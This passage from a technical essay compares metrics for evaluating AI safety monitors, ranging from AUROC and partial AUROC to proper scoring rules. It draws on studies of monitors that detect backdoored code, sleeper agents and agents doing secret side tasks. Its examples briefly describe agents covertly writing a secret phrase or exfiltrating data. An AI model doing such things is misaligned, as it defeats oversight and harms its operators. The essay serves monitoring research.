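Many researchers recommend the precision-recall area when positive cases are rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classification with unbalanced data, gives the usual reason: the many normal cases can dominate AUROC and hide large improvements on the rare ones. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC because most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. It also rejects the precision-recall area, because the paper aims to catch as many positives as possible while limiting the share of alarms that are false.

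McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers for the source of the claim that AUPRC is a better metric than AUROC when classes are imbalanced. They found 424 papers that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make it.

They also showed how the two metrics differ. AUROC is one minus the average of the false-alarm rates at each attack's score. The precision-recall area first divides each rate by the share of all cases that score higher, so errors near the top of the ranking count for more. In the six-score example, swapping the attack at 0.40 with the harmless case at 0.60 raises AUROC by 0.11, as does swapping the attack at 0.01 with the harmless case at 0.02. But the first swap raises average precision by 0.11 and the second by only 0.03.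 The precision-recall area is therefore even less responsive than AUROC to an attack at the bottom of the ranking.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which kind of error does more harm, rather than on how rare the positive cases are. They favor AUROC if misses do more harm and the precision-recall area if false alarms do. Van Calster and colleagues agree that rarity is not the issue and write that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". In their view, AUROC measures how well a model separates the two classes and was never meant to reflect the harm errors do.

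We can test these claims with two hypothetical monitors. A narrow monitor catches half of all attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and ranks everything else at random. A broad monitor catches 95% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 20%, but it cannot rank actions within either the flagged or the unflagged group. The last three rows of the table assume a million actions, 1,000 of them attacks, and give costs in units of one false alarm.

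| | Narrow monitor | Broad monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Precision-recall area, half of cases are attacks | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Precision-recall area, 1 in 1,000 is an attack | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| Lowest cost at a cost ratio of 100 | 51,000 | 100,000 |
| Lowest cost at a cost ratio of 1,000 | 501,000 | 250,000 |
| Attacks among the 1,000 highest scores | about 334 | about 5 |

AUROC ranks the broad monitor higher. That ranking is right for an operator with a cost ratio of 1,000. It is badly wrong for an operator with a ratio of 100, who would do best to ignore all of the broad monitor's alarms, and it is also wrong for a team that can review 1,000 actions. The precision-recall area at the real base rate gives the opposite ranking, which is right for the second operator and the review team but wrong for the first operator. Attacks are equally rare in all three situations, so the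 critics are correct that rarity alone does not settle which metric to use.

Rarity still matters, however. If one action in 100 were an attack, the operator with a cost ratio of 100 would do better with the broad monitor, at a cost of about 248,000 against 501,000. The choice depends on the base rate multiplied by the cost ratio. For a given cost ratio, rarer attacks move the best threshold towards low false-alarm rates, which have little influence on AUROC. The usual advice therefore often leads to the right monitor when attacks are very rare or reviewers are few, although the usual reason for it is wrong.

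An evaluator who follows that advice has to compute the precision-recall area at the base rate expected in deployment. The second row of the table shows no difference in this area between the two monitors on a test set in which half the cases are attacks, such as the one Storf and colleagues used.

*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation for Binary Classification* (Li, 2024) compared 18 metrics across 156 simulated scenarios and found that AUROC ranked models most consistently as the base rate changed. This consistency is useful when a test set's base rate is arbitrary. But the best monitor for an operator can change with the base rate, and AUROC cannot reflect that.

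McDermott and colleagues found another drawback of the precision-recall area. In simulations with two groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%, choosing models by this metric favoured the first group and sometimes worsened the ranking within the second. Results were mixed on real datasets, where the groups' base rates were closer. If coding agents misbehave more often than agents that handle email, a developer who selects monitors this way could end up with one that performs poorly on email agents.

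Rarity does make AUROC noisy. When Hermary and colleagues gave cases random scores in very unbalanced test sets, the lucky runs reached an AUROC of about 0.75. This is expected with a single attack, since a random score could rank it anywhere among the harmless cases.

### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-alarm rate f. The raw area is hard to interpret because even a perfect monitor gets only 0.1 when f is 10%. Dividing by f gives the average catch rate over that range, so a perfect monitor gets 1. A random monitor's ROC curve is the diagonal, which has an area of f²/2 up to f. The chance level after dividing is therefore f/2, or 0.05 when f is 10%.

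Richardson and colleagues use a different scale, the McClish correction, which puts chance at 0.5 and perfection at 1. For a raw area A it is

½ × (1 + (A − f²/2) / (f − f²/2)).

The same curve can have very different values on the two scales. With a limit of 10%, an average catch rate of 0.30 becomes 0.63 after the correction. Readers can learn very little from a partial AUROC reported without its limit and scale.

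With the false-alarm rate limited to 10%, the narrow monitor has an average catch rate of 0.52 and the broad one 0.24, whatever the base rate. This ranking is right for the team with 1,000 reviews and the operator with a cost ratio of 100, but wrong for the operator with a ratio of 1,000, whose best threshold has a false-alarm rate of 20%, which is above the limit.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that partial AUROC's fixed limit on false-alarm rates has no basis in decision theory, because the tolerable rates depend on the base rate and on how many attacks the monitor catches. The objection is fair when researchers choose 10% out of habit, but weaker when the limit comes from a review budget or from a stated cost ratio and base rate. Even then, partial AUROC gives equal weight to every rate below the limit. With a limit of 10%, nine-tenths of the weight falls on rates above 1%, while Claude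 Code's full monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. An operator who already knows the tolerable rate can report the catch rate at that rate instead.

### Tied scores

Monitors that give whole-number scores produce many ties. The full AUROC can handle these by counting each tie as half, which is the same as drawing a straight diagonal line across each group of tied cases on the ROC curve, as Hand recommends. Ties are harder to handle in partial AUROC because the limit can fall in the middle of a group.

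Suppose a monitor gives a 10 to 40% of attacks and 2% of harmless cases, and a 9 to another 40% of attacks and 18% of harmless cases. Flagging only the 10s gives a false-alarm rate of 2%, and flagging the 9s as well raises it to 20%. No threshold gives exactly 10%. The partial AUROC up to 10%, divided by the full width, then depends on how the software handles the ties:

| Treatment of ties | Partial AUROC |
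|---|---|
| Harmless cases first within each tied group | 0.32 |
| Straight line across each tied group | 0.43 |
| Attacks first within each tied group | 0.72 |

The middle value is the most defensible, because an operator could achieve it by flagging a random subset of the 9s. Achieving the last value would require knowing which of the tied cases are attacks. Software can still produce it by accident if it leaves tied cases in their original order and the attacks come first in the file. The precision-recall area has similar problems. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) report in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* that popular tools give different values for this area and tend to overstate the model's performance.

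### Twenty-four monitors on backdoored code

Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, used partial AUROC to compare 24 open-weight language models, with 0.36 to 32 billion parameters, as monitors. Each model read Python solutions to programming-contest problems and judged whether they contained a backdoor, defined here as code that passes the visible tests but fails on a hidden input. The test set had 172 backdoored solutions and 1,203 honest ones. Jha first removed all comments from the code because they often explicitly labeled the backdoor.

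Jha had the monitors answer yes or no and used the difference between the logits of the two answers as the suspicion score, much as in Ferrao and Kumar's readout. Jha chose this over a score from 0 to 10 to avoid ties. It also helped with the weaker models, which could not reliably write a usable number.

With the false positive rate limited to 10%, where chance level is 0.05, the partial AUROCs ranged from 0.028 to 0.803. The weakest monitor was slightly worse than chance, while the best, Qwen3.6-27B, caught 80% of the backdoors on average over that range. Model size was a poor predictor of performance, as OLMo-2-32B, the largest model, reached only 0.166. The prompt also mattered, and one smaller model scored between 0.069 and 0.228 across six versions of it.

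Gemma-4-26B came second with 0.781. The gap of 0.022 between the top two amounts to about four of the 172 attacks, so it is weak evidence that Qwen is better. All of the 20 solutions that Gemma scored highest had backdoors, compared with 17 of Qwen's top 20, so a reviewer with time for only 20 would have done slightly better with Gemma.

These figures are also of little use for judging performance at very low false-alarm rates. A 10% rate means flagging about 120 of the honest solutions, but a 0.4% rate, like that of Claude Code's monitor, means flagging about five.

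## Threshold metrics: the catch rate at a false-alarm limit

An operator who knows the highest false-alarm rate they can tolerate needs only one point on the ROC curve, the catch rate at that limit. The best threshold is the lowest one that keeps false alarms within the limit. The measured catch rate depends heavily on which cases the evaluator uses to find that threshold.

### Setting the threshold and freezing it

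The safest procedure uses two separate groups of harmless cases:

1. Run the monitor on one group and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Work out how many alarms the limit allows. With 1,000 harmless cases and a limit of 1%, it allows ten.
3. Place the threshold just above the eleventh-highest score, so that at most ten cases raise an alarm.
4. Freeze the threshold, run the monitor on the attacks and on the other group of harmless cases, and report both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

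The false-alarm rate in step 4 can be far from the limit. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a guardrail that scores how closely an agent's email reply resembles text the agent has read. For each of two language models, Xiao used 192 harmless replies to set a threshold that allowed at most three false alarms, and none of those replies raised one. On 192 new harmless replies to differently worded requests, the same thresholds raised 15 false alarms (8%) for one model and 69 (36%) for the other. Each set of replies came from only 24 request templates, so chance could explain much of the first model's result, but it could hardly explain the second's.

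A common shortcut is to set the threshold on the same harmless cases used for the test. The false-alarm rate then meets the limit by construction, so the test can't show whether the threshold would hold on new data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) uses this shortcut for its main results, then checks it by setting thresholds on a held-out tenth of the harmless runs and keeping them fixed. For one group of attacks, the share that monitors flagged at the right time fell by about 0.12 on average. Some of that drop may come from poorly placed thresholds, since they were set on only about 58 runs. The shortcut is still a fair way to estimate how well a monitor could do at a given limit if the operator could retune it.

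Evaluators can also go wrong by interpolating, or reading rates off a line between two points on the ROC curve. The false-alarm rate jumps each time the threshold passes another harmless score, and no fixed threshold produces the rates in between. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of detectors for industrial plants, therefore reports the catch rate at the last threshold that stays within the limit. Xiao found that all 21 published pairs of catch and false-alarm rates for the email guardrail came from interpolation. Applying the thresholds directly changed the false-alarm rate in 19 pairs and at least one rate in every pair.

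A single overall false-alarm limit can hide large differences between groups. Suppose coding agents produce 90% of harmless cases and email agents produce the other 10%. If the monitor raises false alarms on 0.1% of the coding cases and 9% of the email cases, its overall rate is just under 1%. Gao points out that an operator can apply the limit to the worst group or give each group its own limit, though several groups in Gao's test data had too few cases for that.

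The same false-alarm rate can also produce very different workloads, depending on how often the detector makes a decision. A plant detector that makes one every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day and a rate of 1% means about 29.

The number of harmless runs in the test set often restricts how low the limit can be. METR built a prototype test of whether monitors notice an agent doing a secret side task, and chose a limit of 5% because a much lower one would have required many more harmless runs. Even at 5%, each threshold depended on only about six of 120 harmless runs. Some confidence intervals were about 50 percentage points wide, compared with at most about ten when METR ignored the uncertainty in the threshold.

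### From privacy research to alignment papers

The practice of reporting catch rates at very low false-alarm rates comes largely from research on membership inference, which is working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) criticized researchers for judging their methods by average accuracy. They imagined one method that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, and another that has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both are right 50.05% of the time, but only the first is a real threat to privacy.

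They found a similar problem in a standard method that labels an image as training data if the model's error on it is small. The method was right 60% of the time on a balanced test, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it identified none of the training images, and it did no better than chance at any rate below 20%. It was good at recognising images that had not been in the training data.

Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic scales and reporting the catch rate at a low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. A logarithmic scale gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much room as the range from 10% to 100%, while an ordinary scale fits all rates below 1% into one-hundredth of the plot's width. They preferred catch and false-alarm rates to precision because the share of members in the population is often unknown. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on a newer membership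 inference method, describes the focus on low false-alarm rates as the field's convention and treats AUROC as supplementary.

A forum post titled *PSA* brought the proposal to alignment research. It responded to an Anthropic blog post about classifiers that detect sleeper agents, which are models that behave badly only when a trigger appears. The classifiers had AUROCs of 97% to 99%, too close together to distinguish them well. *PSA* called for researchers to report catch rates at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to plot ROC curves with logarithmic scales on both axes, so that later papers could compare results directly. A commenter welcomed the idea and supplied a plot and table in this format for Anthropic's classifiers.

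Common reporting points are useful, but the argument for very low false-alarm rates doesn't transfer directly from privacy to monitoring. Someone trying to extract private data loses little by missing most of it, while a monitor's operator may be badly harmed by each missed attack. Low limits for monitors therefore have to be justified by the rarity of attacks and the shortage of reviewers. None of the three reporting points would suit the operator with a cost ratio of 1,000, whose best false-alarm rate was 13%.

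### One number for two kinds of error

Some benchmarks set no false-alarm limit. *AutoMonitor-Bench* collects yes-or-no verdicts from monitors on 3,010 cases, half of which are misbehaviour, and reports the miss rate and the false-alarm rate side by side. Each monitor's verdicts give a single point on its ROC curve, and monitors differ in how readily they flag cases, so two monitors are easy to rank only if one has the lower rate of both errors. Across 22 models the two error rates had a correlation of −0.54, so models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. After training on examples of flattery and bias, one small model had a low miss rate on almost every kind of misbehaviour but flagged 64% to 93% of harmless cases.

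Other researchers combine the two rates into one number. Guan and colleagues proposed g-mean² in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper. It is the catch rate (sensitivity) times the share of harmless cases that raise no alarm (specificity):

g-mean² = TPR × (1 − FPR).

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, used it to track how much a fixed monitor could learn from a model's written reasoning as the model's training progressed. A more familiar summary is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, which works out as

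F1 = 2π × TPR / (π × (1 + TPR) + (1 − π) × FPR).

Unlike g-mean², F1 depends on the base rate π, so it can make the better-behaved of two agents appear harder to monitor even when the monitor works equally well on both. *CoT monitorability*, a blog post about Guan and colleagues' metric, gives the example of a monitor that catches 99% of attacks by every agent, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. F1 is 0.99 for an agent that misbehaves 90% of the time and 0.66 for one that misbehaves 1% of the time (the post gives 0.33, but its formula gives 0.66). The g-mean² is 0.98 for both.

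The same difference affects comparisons of monitors. These are the values for the two versions of Claude Code's monitor:

| | Filter alone | Filter plus slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 93.4% | 83% |
| False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| F1, half of cases are attacks | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| F1, 1 in 100 is an attack | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| F1, 1 in 1,000 is an attack | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| g-mean², any base rate | 0.85 | 0.83 |

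On a balanced test set, the filter alone has a slightly higher F1 than the full monitor, but when attacks are rare, the full monitor's F1 is much higher. Pramod and colleagues reject F1 because it depends on how common attacks are, and misuse is rare in the real world but common in a benchmark built to study it. They instead report the catch rate at a false-alarm limit of 10%.

A stable ranking from g-mean² can still be wrong. G-mean² ranks the filter alone higher at every base rate, but with one attack per 1,000 actions, the full monitor is better for any operator who considers a miss less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. Near these two points, g-mean² weights the two rates about equally, as Peirce's measure does, which at that base rate amounts to counting a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The blog post mentions a related limitation, which is that a monitor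 that catches 64% of attacks with no false alarms has the same g-mean² as one that catches 80% with a false-alarm rate of 20%.

F1 also implicitly weights misses against false alarms, and as in Hand's objection to AUROC, the weighting depends on the monitor being tested. F1 equals twice the number of hits divided by the number of attacks plus the number of alarms. An extra alarm with probability s of being right adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if s is greater than F1/2. For a calibrated monitor, the threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half the maximum F1. Using that threshold treats a miss as 2/F1 − 1 times as bad as a false alarm, where F1 is the maximum. This is 1.5 times as bad if the maximum F1 is 0.8, and 9 times as bad if it is 0.2.

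### Alarms that come in time

All these rates give full credit for an alarm at any point in a run, even after the damage is done. Pramod and colleagues test timing by defining a harm window, which starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends with the tool call that accomplishes the overall goal. In one of their examples, at message 25 the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls within the window. Any alarm on a harmless run still counts as false.

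Results for four monitors built on the same model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, show how much this changes. Each attack here is a harmful goal that a user has split into innocent-looking requests.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC | Catch rate at a 10% limit | First alarm inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| The whole conversation, judging the overall intent | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
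| The whole conversation, judging the agent's current action | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Quotations that a first model extracts from the conversation | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The monitor with the highest AUROC and catch rate had the worst timing. Almost all the lost credit came from alarms before the window opened, often on preparatory steps. Such alarms arguably deserve some credit, because blocking a run early also prevents the harm. When the researchers accepted alarms up to four messages early, credit rose by 0.14 to 0.27 for the five monitors they compared, and the ranking stayed the same.

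Early alarms are a concern, however, because monitors may flag runs in which the agent goes on to refuse. Pramod and colleagues also copied harmful runs and changed them so that the agent refuses at the point where it originally committed to harm. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, far above the 10% limit. The ordinary harmless runs had not revealed this because they contained no harmful requests. The harmless cases used to measure false alarms should therefore include some that closely resemble attacks.

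Sometimes no usable threshold meets the false-alarm limit. The monitor that judged overall intent did well on split-up requests, but on runs with malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, it flagged at least 63% of harmless runs at every threshold. The researchers left its catch rate blank and reported the 63%, which is more informative than an interpolated catch rate.

### Thresholds as attacks become rarer

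F1 depends on the base rate, and so does the threshold that maximises it. In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, Nikolopoulos (2025) simulated scores for rare events and ordinary cases, keeping the two score distributions fixed while varying the base rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. When the distributions overlapped moderately, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.55 to 0.99. On real credit data, the best threshold varied between 0.16 and 0.71 as defaults were removed to reduce their share from 6.6% of borrowers to 0.1%. Nikolopoulos concludes that F1 is unsuitable for extreme risks because maximising it ends up producing almost no alarms.

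The simulated range probably overstates the base rate's effect on the F1 threshold. Balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and one minus the false-alarm rate, does not depend on the base rate, yet its best threshold ranged from 0.24 to 0.60 in the same simulation. Some of the movement must be noise from datasets with only 20 to 100 events. When calculated directly from the two distributions (Beta(5, 3) for events and Beta(2, 8) for other cases), the F1 threshold is about 0.62 at a base rate of 1 in 100 and 0.87 at 1 in a million. The catch rate still falls from about 54% to 5% between those thresholds.

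A rising threshold is not necessarily a fault, though. Nikolopoulos kept the scores fixed as events became rarer, so the same score corresponded to a smaller chance of an event. At a base rate of 1 in a million, a case that scores 0.87 has only about a 3% chance of being an event. After recalibration, the F1 threshold would have fallen from about 30% to about 3%. An operator with a constant cost ratio should also raise the threshold on scores that haven't been recalibrated as attacks become rarer.

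Nikolopoulos proposes alternatives that leave out the base rate, chiefly

TPR / (a × FPR + 1 − a),

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily false alarms count. Their best thresholds moved much less. As Nikolopoulos acknowledges, this fits a situation in which a miss becomes costlier in proportion as events become rarer. That may describe a bank regulator, but a stolen password file does the same damage whether such thefts happen once in a hundred actions or once in a million.

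The threshold for a fixed false-alarm limit doesn't depend on the base rate either. This is reasonable in practice because nearly all cases are harmless, so the number of false alarms that reviewers face hardly changes as attacks become rarer. But the share of alarms that are correct does fall, so an evaluator should also report precision at the expected base rate.

### Near misses and confident misses

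In METR's test, every missed run counts as one miss, however far its score fell below the threshold. In one missed run, the agent wrote a secret phrase into a notes file and checked that it was there. A GPT-5 monitor gave this run a probability of 0.03, and the threshold was 0.12. In another, the agent downloaded and ran a tool for finding security weaknesses, and GPT-4 Turbo gave a probability of 0.0. On the clearer side tasks, the few runs that GPT-5 missed scored just below the threshold. METR also enters a zero when a transcript is too long for the monitor, which happened in 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These unread runs count the same as runs the monitor rated safe.

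The catch rate, F1 and g-mean² all have this limitation because they depend only on which cases raise an alarm. Reporting catch rates at several limits helps a little, because an attack that scores just below the threshold at a 1% limit will probably raise an alarm at 5%, while one that scores near zero will usually be missed at both.

Once an operator has fixed the threshold, though, arguably only the decision matters. Flores and colleagues recommend net benefit for that situation, and it also counts all misses alike.

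The reply holds only if the threshold will stay the same and nothing else, such as a review queue or a system that combines several monitors, uses the score. The same false-alarm limit can produce different thresholds. METR set a separate threshold for each pair of agent and monitor, so a score of 0.11 could be a miss with one agent and a catch with another, but a score of 0.0 would almost certainly be a miss with any agent. Changes in harmless traffic can also move the threshold. An operator who found false alarms on 36% of new replies, as Xiao did, would have to raise the threshold and would then miss the attacks that had scored just above the old one.

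## Log loss and the Brier score: what a confident miss costs

Two of the attacks that monitors missed in METR's test had scores of 0.03 and 0.0, and both count equally as misses in the catch rate. A penalty based on the probability itself can distinguish them. The Brier score is the squared difference between the score p and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for a harmless case), so the penalty is (1 − p)² for an attack and p² for a harmless case. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the monitor assigned to the actual outcome, so the penalty is −ln p for an attack and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless case. Evaluators average either penalty over all cases, and lower averages are better.

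The penalties for a single attack are:

| Score the monitor gave the attack | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 9.21 |

The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so it barely rises once a dangerous action's score falls below 0.01. Log loss has no upper limit and rises by 2.30 every time the score falls by a factor of ten.

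Monitor A gave the password theft a score of 0.4, and monitor B gave it 0.0001. Under the Brier score, the penalty is 0.36 for A and 1.00 for B. Under log loss, it is 0.92 for A and 9.21 for B. The gap between the two Brier penalties would be almost as large if B had given the theft a score of 0.01.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a forecaster believes an action has probability q of being an attack, and reports p. The expected penalty is q times the penalty for reporting p when the action is an attack, plus (1 − q) times the penalty for reporting p when it is harmless. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, call a scoring rule proper if reporting p = q minimises the expected penalty for every q. The rule is strictly proper if no other report does as well.

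For the Brier score, the expected penalty works out as

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. For log loss, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope as p changes is

(p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the minimum is again at p = q, and both rules are strictly proper.

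Developers tune prompts and training to improve a metric, so an improper metric would lead them to distort a monitor's scores, even though few monitors distort their own scores to suit an evaluator. One improper metric is the absolute difference between score and outcome. If an action has probability q of being an attack and the monitor gives it a score of p, the expected difference is q + p(1 − 2q), which falls as p falls whenever q is below 0.5. A developer who minimised it would push the score to 0 for every action with less than an even chance of being an attack. When attacks are rare, that is nearly every action, including many of the attacks.

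A metric can be proper and still penalize a confident miss no more than an uncertain one. Counting errors at a fixed threshold of 0.5 is proper, because an honest report always falls on the right side of 0.5. It isn't strictly proper, because any other report on the same side scores equally well. This rule gives monitors A and B the same penalty for the stolen passwords.

### A proper score as an average over thresholds

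The Brier score and log loss differ in the decisions they average over. Shuford, Albert and Massengill showed in 1966 that proper scores are averages of this kind. As Flores and colleagues recount, Schervish recognised in 1989 that these are yes-or-no decisions with different cost ratios.

An operator's best alarm threshold is c = F / (F + M), which is one minus the c in Hand's objection to AUROC. If F and M add up to 1, a false alarm costs c and a missed attack costs 1 − c. At a threshold of 0.01, for instance, a missed attack costs 99 times as much as a false alarm.

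An operator whose threshold is above p will miss an attack with the score p. An operator whose threshold is below p will raise a false alarm on a harmless case with that score. Adding up these costs over all thresholds, with a weight w(c) on each, gives the two penalties:

attack with score p: ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) w(c) dc

harmless case with score p: ∫ from 0 to p of c w(c) dc.

Any score of this form is proper. If an action has probability q of being an attack, raising an alarm has the lower expected loss exactly when q is above c, so reporting p = q leads to the better choice at every threshold. If the weight is positive everywhere, the score is strictly proper, because any other report leads to the worse choice at some thresholds.

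The reverse also holds: every proper score has this form, under mild conditions. For smooth penalties the proof is short. Write A(p) for the attack penalty and H(p) for the harmless penalty. Since p = q minimises the expected penalty, the slope there is zero:

q A′(q) + (1 − q) H′(q) = 0.

Therefore −A′(q) / (1 − q) equals H′(q) / q, and we write w(q) for this common value. Integrating then gives the two formulas above, provided that a perfect prediction has zero loss. The 2024 paper *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* gives an accessible version of Schervish's more general proof.

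The same equation gives the weights. The Brier score's penalty on a harmless action is p², which has a slope of 2p, and dividing by p gives w = 2. Log loss's penalty on a harmless action is −ln(1 − p), which has a slope of 1/(1 − p), and dividing by p and writing c for p gives w = 1/(c(1 − c)). As a check, integrating 2(1 − c) from p to 1 gives (1 − p)², and integrating 1/c from p to 1 gives −ln p, which are the two scores' penalties on a dangerous action.

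The constant in the Brier score's weight often causes confusion. If c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the weight is 1 and the expected cost is half the Brier score. Flores and colleagues state that it equals the full Brier score, but the proof in their appendix produces the missing factor of 2. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues get an exact match by scaling the two costs to add up to 2 instead of 1. The factor never changes which monitor ranks higher, but converting a Brier score into money or false alarms requires the right one.

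The weights explain the table of penalties. When an attack's score falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the only operators who newly miss it are those with thresholds between these two values:

| Fall in the attack's score | Cost ratios of the operators who newly miss it | Added Brier penalty | Added log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.1 | 1 to 9 | 0.56 | 1.61 |
| 0.1 to 0.01 | 9 to 99 | 0.17 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | 99 to 999 | 0.018 | 2.30 |
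| 0.001 to 0.0001 | 999 to 9,999 | 0.0018 | 2.30 |

The Brier score spreads its weight evenly over thresholds, so only 1% of it falls on thresholds below 0.01. Half falls on thresholds above 0.5, which suit operators who consider a false alarm worse than a missed attack, an unlikely view for anyone running an AI monitor. Log loss spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds, c/(1 − c), where c is the threshold. Operators who consider a missed attack 100 to 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm therefore count as much as those who consider it 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad. This is closer to how people argue about the harm from attacks, but it also puts weight on ratios of a billion. An evaluator can avoid both problems by averaging only over the thresholds that some operator might use.

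### Propriety and severity

Near a score of p, lowering the score by a small amount x increases the penalty by (1 − p) × w(p) × x if the action is an attack and reduces it by p × w(p) × x if the action is harmless. The ratio of the increase to the reduction is (1 − p)/p, whatever the weight w(p). Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a monitor should therefore give an action a score below 0.01 only if fewer than 1 in 100 such actions are attacks. The rules differ in w(p), which determines how much an error near p matters compared with errors elsewhere.

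Suppose 1% of a group of actions are attacks, and a monitor gives every action in the group a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01. Its average Brier penalty rises by about 0.0001, the same increase as if it gave 0.51 to actions with an even chance of being attacks. Under the Brier score, then, understating a risk a hundredfold is no worse than being off by one percentage point in the middle of the scale. Under log loss, the first error raises the average penalty by 0.036 and the second by 0.0002, so understating the risk is about 180 times as bad.

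Buja and colleagues proposed a family of weights that covers both scores and many others:

w(c) = c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1), with α and β above −1.

With these weights, the penalty for an attack with score p is the integral of c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^β from p to 1. Near c = 0, the integrand behaves like c^(α − 1), whose integral down to zero is finite only if α is positive. The penalty for a confident miss is therefore unbounded when α is zero or negative. By the same argument, the penalty for a confident false alarm is unbounded when β is zero or negative.

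| α | β | Scoring rule | Attack scored 0.01 | Attack scored 0.0001 | Upper limit for an attack | Upper limit for a harmless case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Half the Brier score | 0.490 | 0.4999 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | – | 2.79 | 5.11 | 9.09 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1 | – | 3.62 | 8.21 | None | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Log loss | 4.61 | 9.21 | None | None |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | Twice the boosting loss | 19.9 | 200 | None | None |

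Boosting builds a classifier out of many simple ones. Buja and colleagues point out that its loss function relies on extreme probabilities even more than log loss does, and they suspect that boosting works well despite that loss function.

The rule with α = 0 and β = 1 puts no limit on the penalty for a missed attack but caps the penalty for a harmless case at 1, so an evaluator can penalize confident misses without limit and still keep false-alarm penalties bounded. With α = 0.1, the penalty for a missed attack has a maximum, but an attack scored at 0.0001 receives only 56% of it. Whether a penalty is bounded therefore matters less than how quickly it levels off over the range of scores that monitors actually give.

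When α and β are both positive, the weight is centred on a threshold of α/(α + β). Increasing both in the same ratio concentrates the weight around that threshold. With α = 30 and β = 90, nearly all the weight is close to 0.25, and forecasts of 0.5 and 0.85 get almost the same penalty. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule*, call such a rule "practically non-strict".

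### Proper scores that disagree

Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, found that the rankings from three popular proper scores were highly correlated, but that the choice of score could move individual forecasters many places.

Merkle and Steyvers found much larger disagreements. They used several proper scores to rank ten people who had all forecast the same 21 yes-or-no world events on a public website. The rankings by Brier score and by log loss correlated at only 0.15. Forecaster 1 came third by Brier score but last by log loss, because this person often gave extreme probabilities and some of them were wrong. Under log loss, forecaster 7 also rose from sixth place to second, and forecaster 5 from fourth to first. With only ten people and 21 events, the exact correlation means little, but a monitor with a few confident misses would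 fall in the log loss ranking for the same reason forecaster 1 did.

Another of Merkle and Steyvers's comparisons is more relevant to rare attacks. They compared each of 624 forecasters with the average forecast of everyone who had answered the same questions. On this website, a "yes" outcome meant a break with the status quo, such as a new conflict or a change of leader. By Brier score, the average forecast scored better than 519 of the 624 forecasters. Under a rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, which heavily penalises low probabilities for events that happen, it scored better than only 333. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it gave some real changes very low probabilities.

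They suggest choosing α/(α + β) to match the relative cost of a false alarm. When that value was between 0.2 and 0.8, the remaining choice of α and β made little difference to their results, but it mattered more at extreme values. For an operator who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the value is about 0.01, so evaluators of AI monitors can't count on proper scores to agree.

### Checking every proper score at once

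An evaluator can find out whether the choice of score matters without trying every score. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) propose plotting each forecaster's average penalty against the threshold c, where the penalty is 1 − c for a missed attack and c for a false alarm. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy, who drew similar curves for weather forecasts in 1977.

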